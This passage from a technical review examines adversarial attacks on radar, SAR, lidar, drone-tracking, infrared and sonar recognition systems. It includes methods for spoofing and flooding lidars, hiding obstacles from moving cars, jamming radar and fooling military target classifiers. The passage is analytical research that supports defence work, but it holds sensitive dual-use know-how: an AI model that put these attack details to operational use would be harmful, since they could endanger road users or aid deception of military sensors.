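| Sun: 5 measured airliners, familiar jamming | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Sun: 5 measured airliners, new jamming | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| Zhao: 12 simulated aircraft | 94.0% | 86.3% |
| Zhao: 3 measured aircraft | 96.3% | 95.4% |

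All the networks in Zhao and colleagues' simulated test received the same profiles, so at least 7.6 percentage points of the best rival's error were avoidable. An engineer who saw only that rival's result might have blamed the jamming. On measured data, their network's advantage was less than one point, perhaps because three classes are easy to separate.

Sun and colleagues gave their network the calculated ghost pattern as an extra input, which helped mainly against unfamiliar jamming. Without the pattern, accuracy on new jamming settings fell by 3.7 points for both simulated and measured aircraft. On familiar settings, it fell by only 0.2 points for simulated aircraft and 0.6 for measured ones. Their results show the network beating the second-best one by 7.22 points on measured aircraft under new jamming. They claim a lead of 8.69 points, but that is the lead over the third-best network.

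Only the aircraft echoes were measured. Zhao and colleagues generated the jamming by computer and added it to the recorded profiles. Sun and colleagues apparently did too, since the same 5,661 recordings appear under every jamming setting. Neither study shows how the networks would perform against a real jammer, whose signals would also pass through its own imperfect electronics and the radar's receiver.

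Accuracy also fell as conditions worsened. Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of about 76% on the 12 simulated aircraft when the jamming and the noise each had ten times the target's energy. Guessing would give 8.3%, so the profiles still contained useful information. The errors in the other 24% of cases could be unavoidable, or they could come from faults that a better network would avoid.

These results also depend on the attacker. The simulated jamming signals did not depend on which aircraft was present, and none was designed to make one type look like another. Zhao and colleagues list a jammer bandwidth of 10 MHz, which corresponds to a resolution of 15 m. If the false echoes had that bandwidth, they were too coarse to reproduce an aircraft's detailed profile, and the network's task was easier than it would be against a jammer that copied the full pulse and imitated another aircraft.

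## Fooling a radar classifier by changing the scene

The jammers in those experiments were not tailored to the network that would classify the signal. An adversary who knows what a network has learned might fool it with a much smaller change to the signal. A few reflectors, or a different surface on a tank, could be enough to change its label even if most of the tank's echo remained. Researchers have simulated such attacks, each time adding one or more realistic constraints that the pixel attacks described earlier lacked.

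### Why an attacker cannot print a pixel pattern on a tank

A pattern calculated for a radar image specifies which pixels to brighten or darken. Radar does not detect printed colours, so an attacker on the ground can only alter the waves that the vehicle and its surroundings reflect. How the radar forms its image then determines where the alteration appears and what it looks like.

A physical change to the scene always affects several pixels of the radar image, because even an ideal point reflector produces a spread-out response with fainter peaks around it. The change may also appear in an unexpected place, because the radar positions echoes by their distance. For example, a reflector on top of a turret appears displaced towards an airborne radar because it is nearer to the radar than the hull directly below it.

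Brightness is just as hard to control, because waves can reinforce or cancel one another. If the existing echo in a pixel has an amplitude of 1 and a small reflector adds a wave of amplitude 0.5, the result is 1.5 when the two waves arrive in step and 0.5 when they arrive exactly out of step. As with a jammer's copied pulse, a shift of 8 mm at 9.6 GHz turns one case into the other. A slightly different aspect angle would disturb the thousands of small changes that a pixel attack may need.

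### Adding simulated reflectors

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* dropped the assumption that an attacker can edit pixels freely. Its scattering-centre model treats a radar echo as the sum of echoes from simple shapes such as corners, spheres and cylinders. Seven numbers describe each shape: its strength, its two coordinates, its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. A standard imaging calculation turns these numbers into a patch of pixels, including the fainter peaks. The attack, called SMGAA, adjusts the numbers to raise the network's loss. With three shapes, it has at most 21 numbers to choose, whereas a pixel attack on the same 88 × 88 image has 7,744.

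The test used 1,000 MSTAR images that eight networks had all classified correctly. The simulated attacker knew the network and the viewing direction. On average, one scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of the images, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. When three scatterers designed against one network were tested on the others, they fooled them on only 25.7% of the images on average. The study did not test scatterers in random positions, so it does not show how much of the effect any bright point would produce.

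The researchers compared SMGAA with PGD, the pixel attack described earlier. They let PGD change each pixel by no more than the scatterer's average change, which was less than one grey level out of 255.

| Network | Fooled by one scatterer | Fooled by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| AConvNet | 60.4% | 2.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6% | 5.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2% | 99.2% |
| ResNet50 | 50.2% | 10.6% |
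| VGG11 | 49.5% | 6.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8% | 87.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5% | 100.0% |

A network's resistance to small pixel changes does not reliably predict its resistance to a scatterer. AConvNet withstood PGD best but was the second easiest to fool with a scatterer, while MobileNetV2 showed the reverse pattern. Adversarial training with PGD raised AConvNet's accuracy under a stronger PGD attack from 41.9% to 86.5%, but its accuracy under one scatterer stayed at about 39%. Image processing was also less effective against scatterers. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut PGD's average fooling rate from 42.4% to 3.1%, but reduced that of one scatterer only from 53.7% to 40.1%.

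SMGAA often places its scatterers in the vehicle's radar shadow. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, object that little radar energy reaches the shadow, so a real reflector there would hardly appear in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar does. They therefore gave up the freedom to put scatterers anywhere and required them to lie on the vehicle. Their attack maximises

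*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + *w* · (average of *S* over the scatterers)

where *x*′ is the altered image and *w* sets the weight of the second term. The score *S* has the same value everywhere on the vehicle and falls steeply outside it. It has no influence while a scatterer stays on the vehicle, but pulls it back if the search for a higher loss moves it off.

This attack succeeded more often than SMGAA in a test on 100 MSTAR images and nine networks. Before comparing the two, Ye and colleagues deleted every scatterer that lay off the vehicle. This removed many of SMGAA's scatterers, because its search did not require them to be on the vehicle. The result shows that SMGAA's solutions depend heavily on places where a reflector would not work. Like the earlier study, this one did not compare the attack with random positions.

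Both attacks add the greyscale image of the scatterers to the greyscale image of the vehicle. The SMGAA paper justifies this on the grounds that image formation is linear, so the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images. But this holds only if the images keep their phase, which greyscale images discard. Two waves of amplitude 1 add up to 2 in greyscale, while the true result can be anything from 0 to 2 and averages about 1.3. The error is small for a strong reflector against dark ground. It is largest where the reflector overlaps bright points of the vehicle, and Ye and colleagues require the reflector to be placed there.

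### Changing the vehicle's surface

Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, avoided the problem of adding images by simulating the altered vehicle from the start. Their software, RaySAR, follows rays from the radar to a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and back, including multiple bounces and shadows. The attack adds no objects. It changes how strongly each of the thousands of small surfaces in the model reflects and scatters the rays:

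new coefficient = (1 − *a*) · (vehicle's coefficient) + *a* · (ground's coefficient)

At *a* = 0 the surface is unchanged, and at *a* = 1 it reflects like the ground around the vehicle. RaySAR does not provide gradients, so Cui and colleagues estimated them by slightly changing a batch of coefficients, rerunning the simulation and measuring how much the loss changed.

Cui and colleagues also optimised one set of coefficients to work from 36 directions around the vehicle, rather than from a single view as before. The table gives the results for ResNet50, which had classified every unaltered test image correctly. In the random version, they changed the same kinds of coefficient without optimising them.

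| Vehicle | Fooled by random changes | Fooled by optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 | 0% | 100% |
| 2S1 | 11.1% | 97.2% |
| ZIL-131 | 0% | 86.1% |
| T-72 | 0% | 83.3% |
| ZSU-23-4 | 0% | 19.4% |
| BTR-60 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 1.9% | 64.4% |

The choice of coefficients clearly mattered, though the comparison would be stronger if both versions had moved them towards the ground's values by the same average amount. Cui and colleagues do not report these averages. The attack's success also varied with the network and the viewing direction. On the T-72, it always fooled DenseNet121 but fooled one transformer, a newer type of network, on only 16.7% of images. When Cui and colleagues viewed the altered T-72 at one-degree intervals, the average success rate across ten networks ranged from 84% in one 60° sector to 48% in another.

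Everything in this experiment is simulated, including the images used to train the classifiers. RaySAR approximates radar reflection with formulas from optics, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that it needs scarce data on material properties. Cui and colleagues did not identify materials that would produce the optimised coefficients, so it is unclear whether anyone could build the altered vehicle.

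### When the attacker does not know the viewing angle

Lemeire and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the aspect angle, and looked for one arrangement of reflectors that works from many directions. Their method, SAIPAS, still assumes that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and, in the main test, the network's weights. It chooses the reflectors *r* that maximise the average loss over *N* views of the scene *s*:

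(1/*N*) · Σ *L*(*f*(*O*ₙ(*s*) + *O*ₙ(*r*)), *y*)

Here *O*ₙ is the forward model for view *n*. The formula relies on the assumption that the image of a sum is the sum of the images:

*O*ₙ(*s* + *r*) ≈ *O*ₙ(*s*) + *O*ₙ(*r*)

MSTAR contains no pictures of its vehicles with these reflectors, but this assumption let Lemeire and colleagues take *O*ₙ(*s*) from the real recordings and simulate only *O*ₙ(*r*). For each reflector, they added up the echoes from fifteen paths that a wave can take between its three plates, with one, two or three bounces. They then passed the total through the steps that turn a radar signal into an image. Because the vehicles in MSTAR are not perfectly centred, the researchers also fitted a box to the vehicle in each picture, so that a simulated reflector kept its place relative to the vehicle.

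An arrangement with a high average loss does not necessarily fool the network from every direction. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and two views. An arrangement that results in a *p* of 0.3 in both views fools the network twice, with an average loss of 1.20. One that results in a *p* of 0.9 in one view and 0.01 in the other fools it only once, but its average loss is 2.36, so the search would select it.

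A corner reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth, so four can cover the full circle. The table shows results for AConvNet on MSTAR.

| Simulated attack | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, random arrangement | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised | 82.2% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
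| One reflector, viewing angle known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The attack is much harder when the attacker doesn't know the viewing angle. Four reflectors then fool the classifier on 69.1% of the images, whereas one is nearly always enough when the attacker knows the exact view. When Lemeire and colleagues let each reflector face any direction, the rate fell to 47.3%, even though the options still included every arrangement available before. The search must therefore have missed better solutions, so 69.1% is not an upper limit. It may still be slightly optimistic for this particular method, because they picked the search settings that gave the highest fooling rate.

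The data also cover a narrower range of unknown angles than the name "aspect-angle-invariant" suggests. Seven of the ten vehicles appear only at depression angles of 15° and 17°. For those vehicles, the experiment shows that the attack can work from many azimuths but provides almost no evidence about steeper depression angles.

Lemeire and colleagues conclude from the random arrangements that the attack exploits vulnerabilities of the network rather than merely adding conspicuous bright points. The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% supports this, but the comparison is not quite fair because the random arrangements also had random tilts. If the tilts were spread evenly over the permitted range, about two in five reflectors pointed too far upwards to return much energy at MSTAR's usual depression angles. Even if the other three in five caused all the errors, they would have fooled the network only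 about 13% of the time, still far below 69.1%. A better control would keep the optimised tilts and randomise only the positions.

The team also tried arrangements built for one network on four others. Those built for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. This may be partly because AlexNet is more fragile in general, since it had also been much more sensitive than AConvNet to plain noise. Attacks built on the other networks worked less well when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool, as it had been with SMGAA's single scatterer. An adversary without access to the classifier could therefore succeed, but would struggle to predict how often.

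### What the sum of images leaves out

Adding two images cannot show one object hiding another. A real reflector blocks the part of the vehicle behind it, and the vehicle blocks any reflector in its radar shadow. The SAIPAS search allows a reflector to face the vehicle, which could then stand between the reflector and the radar. Suppose the attack worked equally well in all directions, but the hull hid the only reflector that would otherwise be visible in a fifth of all views. Those images would show an ordinary vehicle, and the fooling rate would fall from 69% to about 55%. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring occlusion may exaggerate the range of angles from which the reflectors work.

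The sum also omits waves that bounce between the hull and a reflector, and SAIPAS does not model reflections from the ground beneath the reflector. Either effect can strengthen or weaken the return. The strength of the simulated reflectors is also assumed, because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. Lemeire and colleagues set the peak brightness of a reflector facing the radar to half the vehicles' average peak brightness. In the field, a reflector of the same size might appear brighter or dimmer.

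Further difficulties would arise outside the simulation. The flight path may deviate from a straight line, surfaces are rough, and reflectors at the calculated positions may block a vehicle's optics or moving parts. Reflectors on the ground also stay behind if the vehicle drives off.

A test on a real SAR system would show how much these gaps matter. Lemeire and colleagues report that there have been no such tests, and their information appears to be recent, since their manuscript cites a web page accessed on 6 October 2026. The SMGAA paper had named a real-world test as future work in 2022. There is even less evidence for range profiles. Cui and colleagues list Huang's 2020 study of range profiles among attacks that alter recorded data. A physical version of such an attack would give the attacker little control, since a reflector adds a peak at one distance and leaves most of the profile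 unchanged.

Fooling rates from these simulations are also hard to compare. When the viewing angle was known, a single simulated reflector fooled AConvNet on up to 99.2% of MSTAR images in SAIPAS but on 60.4% in SMGAA. Lemeire and colleagues declined to rank their method against earlier ones because each method limits and simulates the physical change differently, and an attack can reach a very high fooling rate by making unrealistic changes.

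### Taking energy away

Reflectors mostly add bright points, which an operator may notice. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) instead subtract a calculated pattern from the part of the image that contains a ship. They limit the pattern's average strength to a fraction of the ship's brightness, so the ship looks dimmer but keeps its structure. They drop the assumption that an attacker can replace part of the image with an arbitrary patch.

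The attack targeted a ship detector rather than a classifier. On 100 test images from a dataset of almost 40,000 ships, it reduced the detector's mean average precision from 97.9 to 37.2. The share of ships missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image.

The most effective of three earlier patch attacks reduced precision to 64.0. But Zhang and colleagues put the earlier patches in random places and their own patch on the ship, using the dataset's labels to find it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of its position. A plain patch that dimmed the ship by the same amount would have been a more useful control, because it would show whether the calculated pattern matters.

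They propose that a jammer could produce the subtraction, but they altered only finished images. To halve the amplitude of an echo, a jammer has to send an inverted copy half as strong. If the copy has a phase error φ, the remaining amplitude is

√(1.25 − cos φ)

This is 0.5 for a perfect copy but more than 1 once the phase error exceeds about 76°. At 9.6 GHz, a distance error of just over 3 mm is enough to make the ship brighter instead of dimmer.

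### Excess and irreducible error in these results

The fooling rates in these studies mix excess and irreducible error. A reflector can raise the classifier's loss by exploiting a flaw in the network, which causes excess error, or by covering the part of a tank that distinguishes it from a truck, which causes irreducible error. The attacks search only for a higher loss, so they do not separate the two.

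Retraining gives a lower bound on the avoidable error. The SMGAA paper reports retraining AConvNet with a quick version of the attack. The network's accuracy under attack rose from 39.6% to 80.8% with one scatterer and from 8.1% to 46.3% with three, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one point. If the attack was equally good at finding both networks' errors, at least 41 points of the original network's error with one scatterer and 38 points with three were avoidable. The retrained network still failed on 53.7% of images with three scatterers. Those failures may be unavoidable, or the quick version of the attack may have been too weak to train the network well.

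Another of their tests suggests a fault in the processing. When the researchers allowed a scatterer to be half a decibel stronger than the vehicle's brightest point, the average fooling rate on 100 images rose from 45.6% to 69.0%. Some of the increase may come from the stronger scatterer itself. But many systems divide each image by its brightest pixel before classifying it, so a scatterer at that limit also dims the rest of the image by about 6%. Multiplying every pixel by the same number removes no information, so any errors the dimming causes are excess error.

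Attacks that weaken an echo are more likely to raise the irreducible error. As *a* approaches 1 in Cui and colleagues' formula, the vehicle reflects like the ground, and only its shape and shadow distinguish it. The attenuation patch likewise makes a ship more like the sea around it, and no detector could find a ship that matched the sea exactly. This could explain some of the missed ships but not every false alarm. The patch changes only the area around the ship, so false alarms in untouched water come from measurements as good as those before the attack.

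## Attacks on lidar, automotive radar, cameras, infrared and sonar

Physical attacks on SAR classifiers exist only in simulation, but researchers have attacked lidars and cameras with real lasers, printed patterns, cars and drones. Most of this work concerns self-driving cars, whose software must find vehicles and pedestrians in sensor data much as ATR software finds tanks. Several teams, however, measured what a real laser could do to the sensor and then simulated the effect on the software.

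### How laser light adds and removes points

A lidar fires each laser pulse in a known direction, so the delay of the reflection gives the position of one point in space. Thousands of these points form a point cloud. If a pulse from another laser reaches the receiver and overrides the true reflection, the lidar records a point at the wrong distance. The attacker can move that point only along the line of the lidar's pulse. Placing it to within 10 cm requires timing the attacking pulse to within 0.7 billionths of a second.

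An attacker who can predict when the lidar will fire can choose the distance of each false point and arrange the points in the shape of a car. Most lidars discard points closer than a minimum distance, so the attacker can also hide a real car by moving its points into that range. An attacker who cannot predict the firing can flood the receiver with pulses, which scatters the measurements to random distances so that they no longer show the object's shape.

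Like repeater jamming, these attacks do not require a defect in the sensor's circuits. Software cannot tell that a single point is false from its position alone, so at that level the weakness is in the sensing. But a car appears as many points, and their pattern may still reveal the deception.

### Fake cars that light passes through

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a nonexistent car about five metres ahead. Their laser could inject points across only about 8° of the horizontal view, and when the points formed a simple shape, such as a wall, Apollo's neural network did not report an obstacle. They then used the network's internals to choose the positions of the points. An ordinary search succeeded 30% of the time, and one that also sampled many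 starting positions succeeded about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the fake car made a moving vehicle brake hard and kept another waiting at a traffic light.

About 60 false points were enough to fake a car, although a real car at that distance produces about 2,000 points across 15°. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A real car can also produce few points if it is far away or partly hidden by another vehicle. The team took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a set of street recordings, and moved each car's points to a clear spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar. Three detectors of different designs still reported every one as a car, and in nearly all cases their confidence changed by less than 10%. The result was the same for 100 cars moved from more than 30 metres away.

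No real car could produce these measurements. A laser pulse stops at the first solid surface, so a nearby car with nothing in front of it returns a dense set of points and hides the road behind it. The detectors had learned to recognise a partly hidden car from its visible part without checking whether anything was hiding the rest.

This shared fault allowed an attack that required no knowledge of the network. Sun and colleagues copied points from partly hidden cars, or generated them from a computer model of a car, and placed them in front of the lidar. With more than 60 points, the fake cars fooled each of the three detectors over 80% of the time. By contrast, all 20 sets of points made to fool Apollo with Cao and colleagues' method failed against the other two detectors.

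Most of these tests were digital. The team found in measurements that their laser could reliably inject up to 200 points into a real lidar, and they stayed within that limit when adding points to the KITTI recordings. They also recorded two sets of points from the laser in a laboratory. These sets fooled the three detectors 75% to 98% of the time when added to the recordings.

Sun and colleagues then wrote a check, called CARLO, that applies the rule the detectors had missed. For each box that a detector draws around a supposed car, it can calculate two ratios:

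*f* = (volume inside the box that laser light passed through) / (volume of the box)

*g* = (points behind the box) / (all points in the box's direction)

Both ratios, *f* and *g*, are low for a real car, which blocks the light, and high for a sparse fake. The values of *f* for real and fake cars did not overlap, but calculating *f* took about 100 milliseconds per car. Calculating *g* took 5 milliseconds, but *g* was less reliable because of points on the ground. CARLO therefore uses *g* for the clear cases and *f* for the rest.

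The check cut the average success of the attack from about 80% to 5.5% without making the detectors worse at finding real cars. The check used only the point cloud that the detectors already had, so about 75 percentage points of their error under attack were excess error. The attack thus worked because the lidar could not reject the false light and the networks did not use the evidence that the resulting object was impossible.

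When Sun and colleagues retrained two detectors with fake cars added to the training data, the attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Both detectors also became much worse at finding real cars that were hard to see. Retraining removed only a small part of the avoidable error, so an engineer who tried nothing else might have wrongly concluded that point clouds could not separate real cars from fakes.

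CARLO also withstood an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to make the detector draw a smaller box. But this attacker could only shift and rotate a given set of points as a whole, so the test provides little evidence of how CARLO would perform against cleverer arrangements. Sun and colleagues also acknowledged that if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points in the right places, arguably no software could detect the attack.

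### What newer lidars changed

Attackers passed that limit within three years, at least on one sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), whereas earlier studies had relied almost entirely on one, the Velodyne VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 across more than 80°. That is enough to draw a complete car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a fault in the network, and an occlusion check may not detect the fake car.

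Individual points in the copy missed their intended positions by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm from one frame to the next. At ten frames a second, this shift looks like a speed of 3.5 m/s, so software that compared frames might notice a supposedly stationary car jumping back and forth.

The VLP-16 was also the only lidar on which the team could draw a chosen shape. Some other models fire several pulses at once, so one false pulse creates several points at the same distance. Many newer models randomly vary the time between pulses, which prevents an attacker from predicting when the next one will fire. The Hesai XT32 appears to mark its pulses by sending them in pairs with a particular spacing, a method called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

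| Lidar | Feature | Points injected | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

The injected points on the lidars with random timing were scattered noise, so a high count does not mean that an attacker could create a convincing car. The low figures for the OS1-32 do not prove that it is secure either, because the team had no laser to match its unusual wavelength.

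To estimate the effect on recognition, Sato and colleagues simulated a fake car with the position errors they had measured. They used one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets. The last column averages the results over the random timing of five lidars.

| Training data | Fake car detected, predictable timing | Fake car detected, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
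| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Random timing scatters the fake car's points by metres or tens of metres, yet the detector trained on nuScenes still reported a car every time. The versions trained on Waymo's and Apollo's data usually did not under the same attack. The measurement therefore contained evidence against the fake car, and much of the nuScenes version's error looks like excess error. The difference may be partly due to sensitivity, because the nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten points, which helps with distant cars but also makes it easy to fool. The test also counted any detected object that overlapped the fake car's position, however slightly, as a successful attack.

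Fingerprinting, by contrast, protected better against removal than against injection. It reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average, because the roughly 100 false points that got past it were enough for a fake car. Removing 100 points from a real car leaves most of it visible, so the success of removal fell by 63%. Random timing gave less protection against removal, because flooding does not depend on knowing when the lidar fires. In a test with real vehicles, flooding a lidar hid five cars from Apollo's network for more than ten seconds.

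### Hiding an obstacle from a moving car

The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) called Cao and colleagues' 2019 attack highly impractical in real traffic because the attacker has to keep the laser aimed at a moving sensor. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues addressed that objection with equipment that tracked the lidar automatically. Earlier tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h. The new attack worked from the roadside against a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. Flooding the lidar hid the object ahead at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance.

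They also developed a version of the attack for lidars with pulse fingerprinting. It removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20° wide and 16° high, and at 60 km/h it succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. In another test, a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program, failed to detect a mock vehicle ahead and crashed into it. In these trials, the researchers tested the whole chain from sensor to brakes, but they assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, so the attack could succeed less often in ordinary traffic.

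Flooding a lidar with random points may be easier to detect than a convincing fake car. Software cannot recover the shape of a car hidden by the points, but it may detect that part of the view has turned into noise and slow the vehicle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that such attacks typically cause abrupt changes in point density and stop working when the interference stops. The paper itself studies malware inside the lidar that an attacker activates with a modulated signal. As with the altered circuits in the *SenTrojan* study, the attacker would have to tamper with the sensor beforehand.

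The lidar's original signal may also retain some of the information lost from the point cloud. The receiver measures how the light's strength changes over time, then usually reduces this curve to one or a few distances. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, and proposes reconstructing the scene from the full curve instead. To the extent that this works, a system that keeps the original signal can avoid an error that is irreducible for software that receives only the points.

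An attacker can also deceive lidar software without a laser. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from lidar-based detection 80% of the time. The lidar measured the vehicle and the object correctly, so the weakness was probably in the detection model.

### False distances and speeds in automotive radar

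Most car radars transmit a continuous wave in repeated sweeps, during which the frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. If the frequency rises by *S* hertz per second, an echo from distance *R* differs from the current transmission by

*f* = 2*RS*/*c*

The radar measures *f* and uses it to calculate distance. A device that delays the wave before returning it, as a repeater jammer does, makes an object appear farther away. If the device instead slightly raises the frequency of the returned wave, *f* decreases and the object appears closer, possibly closer than the device itself.

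The radar calculates speed from the change in the echo's phase between sweeps. If the phase changes by φ over a time *T*, the speed is λφ/(4π*T*). An attacker who adjusts the phase from sweep to sweep can therefore create a false speed too.

A radar's distance and speed readings have to agree, so software can check them against each other, much as it can use occlusion to check lidar data. An object approaching at 10 m/s should be 10 metres closer after one second. If its distance has not changed, one of the readings is wrong, and a tracker that accepts both has a model weakness. An attacker who changes both readings consistently would pass this check, and the radar would need other evidence, such as the direction of the echo, to detect the deception.

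A passive tag or tile transmits no signal and can only change how an object reflects the radar's wave. A tilted surface weakens the echo by reflecting energy away from the radar, and absorbing material also weakens it. A tag that alters the phase or polarisation may change the object's apparent shape or position. The success rate can't be worked out from these principles alone, because it would depend on the radar's beam, its waveform and its tracking software.

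### An umbrella that draws in drones

Camera-guided drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking network stores a picture of the person and draws a box around the best match in each new frame. Since an object looks half as tall at twice the distance, the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. If something makes the network draw a box half as tall as the person, the drone flies towards the person until the distance has halved.

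In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) pulled drones closer with a patterned umbrella that shrinks the box a drone's tracker draws around its target. They calculated patterns for four tracking networks whose internals they knew. Their "progressive" version contains smaller and smaller features, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

They first tested the patterns by carrying a drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. The two progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, and none of the other patterns did. All of the patterns brought it within 9 metres every time, but the seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so several trials already met that criterion at the start.

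Xie and colleagues then tested three commercial drones without knowing their software, with ten flights each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed or came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

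Ten flights give only rough estimates of the success rates, since six successes in ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the flights show that a printed pattern can change how commercial products behave, which is stronger evidence than a changed label on a recorded image.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, which suggests that an umbrella alone was not enough. The successful pattern was not a progressive one, and it looked somewhat like a standing person. The drones may simply have followed a small picture of a person, which would make the attack more like an ordinary decoy than a pattern that exploits obscure features of a network. In tests on recorded video, printed photographs of the person being tracked scored 36.0% on average, compared with 53.6% for the progressive patterns on the networks they were made for. A photograph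 would therefore be a useful comparison on the commercial drones too.

Patterns made for one network seldom worked on another. The progressive patterns had an average success rate of 4.0% on other networks and the simpler ones 13.1%, so knowing the target's software made the attacks much more effective.

These failures are probably model weaknesses, because the camera recorded the umbrella correctly and a person watching the video would see that the target had not shrunk. Checking the tracker's output for consistency did not reliably expose the attack. One existing check raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases, but in only 2.8% once Xie and colleagues had designed the pattern to produce plausible boxes. Another still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, but it also did so for 66.3% of cases with a plain umbrella, so its alarms would be of little use. Both checks used the same video as the tracker,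 whereas an independent measurement of distance would contradict the shrinking box.

### Infrared cameras and sonar

The heat radiation that an infrared camera records depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it emits at that temperature. A surface with low emissivity radiates little and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings. The total energy that reaches the camera is proportional to

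ε*T*⁴ + (1 − ε)*T*ₛ⁴

where ε is the emissivity, *T* the surface temperature and *T*ₛ the temperature of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. Take a panel at 57 °C in surroundings at 17 °C. With an emissivity of 0.95, it looks like an ideal radiator at about 55 °C. With an emissivity of 0.2, it looks like one at about 26 °C. Real cameras record only part of the spectrum, which changes the exact figures.

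A single-band infrared camera records one number per pixel, which is not enough to determine both temperature and emissivity. A hot panel with low emissivity and a cooler panel with high emissivity can therefore look identical, and the image does not record the difference between them. If the vehicle's outline remains visible, though, software that changes its label because of a few warm or cool patches may be failing to use evidence that is still in the image. A second infrared band or an ordinary camera could help distinguish cases that look the same in one band.

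Sonar, like radar, is vulnerable to delayed copies of its signal, but the copies need less precise timing because sound is far slower than light. A delay of one millisecond moves a false object by 75 cm in water and about 17 cm in air. Placing a false underwater echo to within 10 cm requires timing to about 0.13 milliseconds, whereas lidar requires timing 200,000 times more precise. Imitating a whole object is harder than placing one echo. Sound also reaches the receiver after reflecting off the surface and seabed, and a false source in a different place would produce different reflections. A sonar with several receivers can compare directions and arrival times, as separate radar receivers can.

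### Whether combining sensors solves the problem

Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors before the system decides what it has found. Some systems combine the raw data or the features a network calculates from them, while others compare finished detections or tracks. Fusion is appealing because an attacker would have to deceive all the sensors in the same way at the same time.

The earlier example, with tanks centred on +2 and trucks on −2, shows why this may not be enough. Suppose a lidar and a camera each give such a reading, with independent noise, and the attacker can shift only the lidar's. A simple fusion rule adds the two readings and classifies the target as a tank if the sum is positive.

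| Largest shift of the lidar reading | Error when adding both readings | Error using the camera alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 92.1% | 2.3% |

Without an attack, fusion makes a tenth as many errors as the camera. Under a strong attack, it does worse than guessing, even though the camera data still allow an error rate of 2.3%. The second sensor has lowered the minimum achievable error, but the fusion rule does not use this improvement. A better rule would rely less on the lidar when the readings disagree strongly, but with only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

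An attacker can also avoid causing a disagreement between the sensors. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton and colleagues injected a few tens of lidar points along the line of sight to a real object. The camera detects an object in that direction but does not measure distance directly, so it does not clearly contradict false points at another distance. The attack compromised three lidar-only designs and five models that combined lidar with a camera, and required no knowledge of the software.

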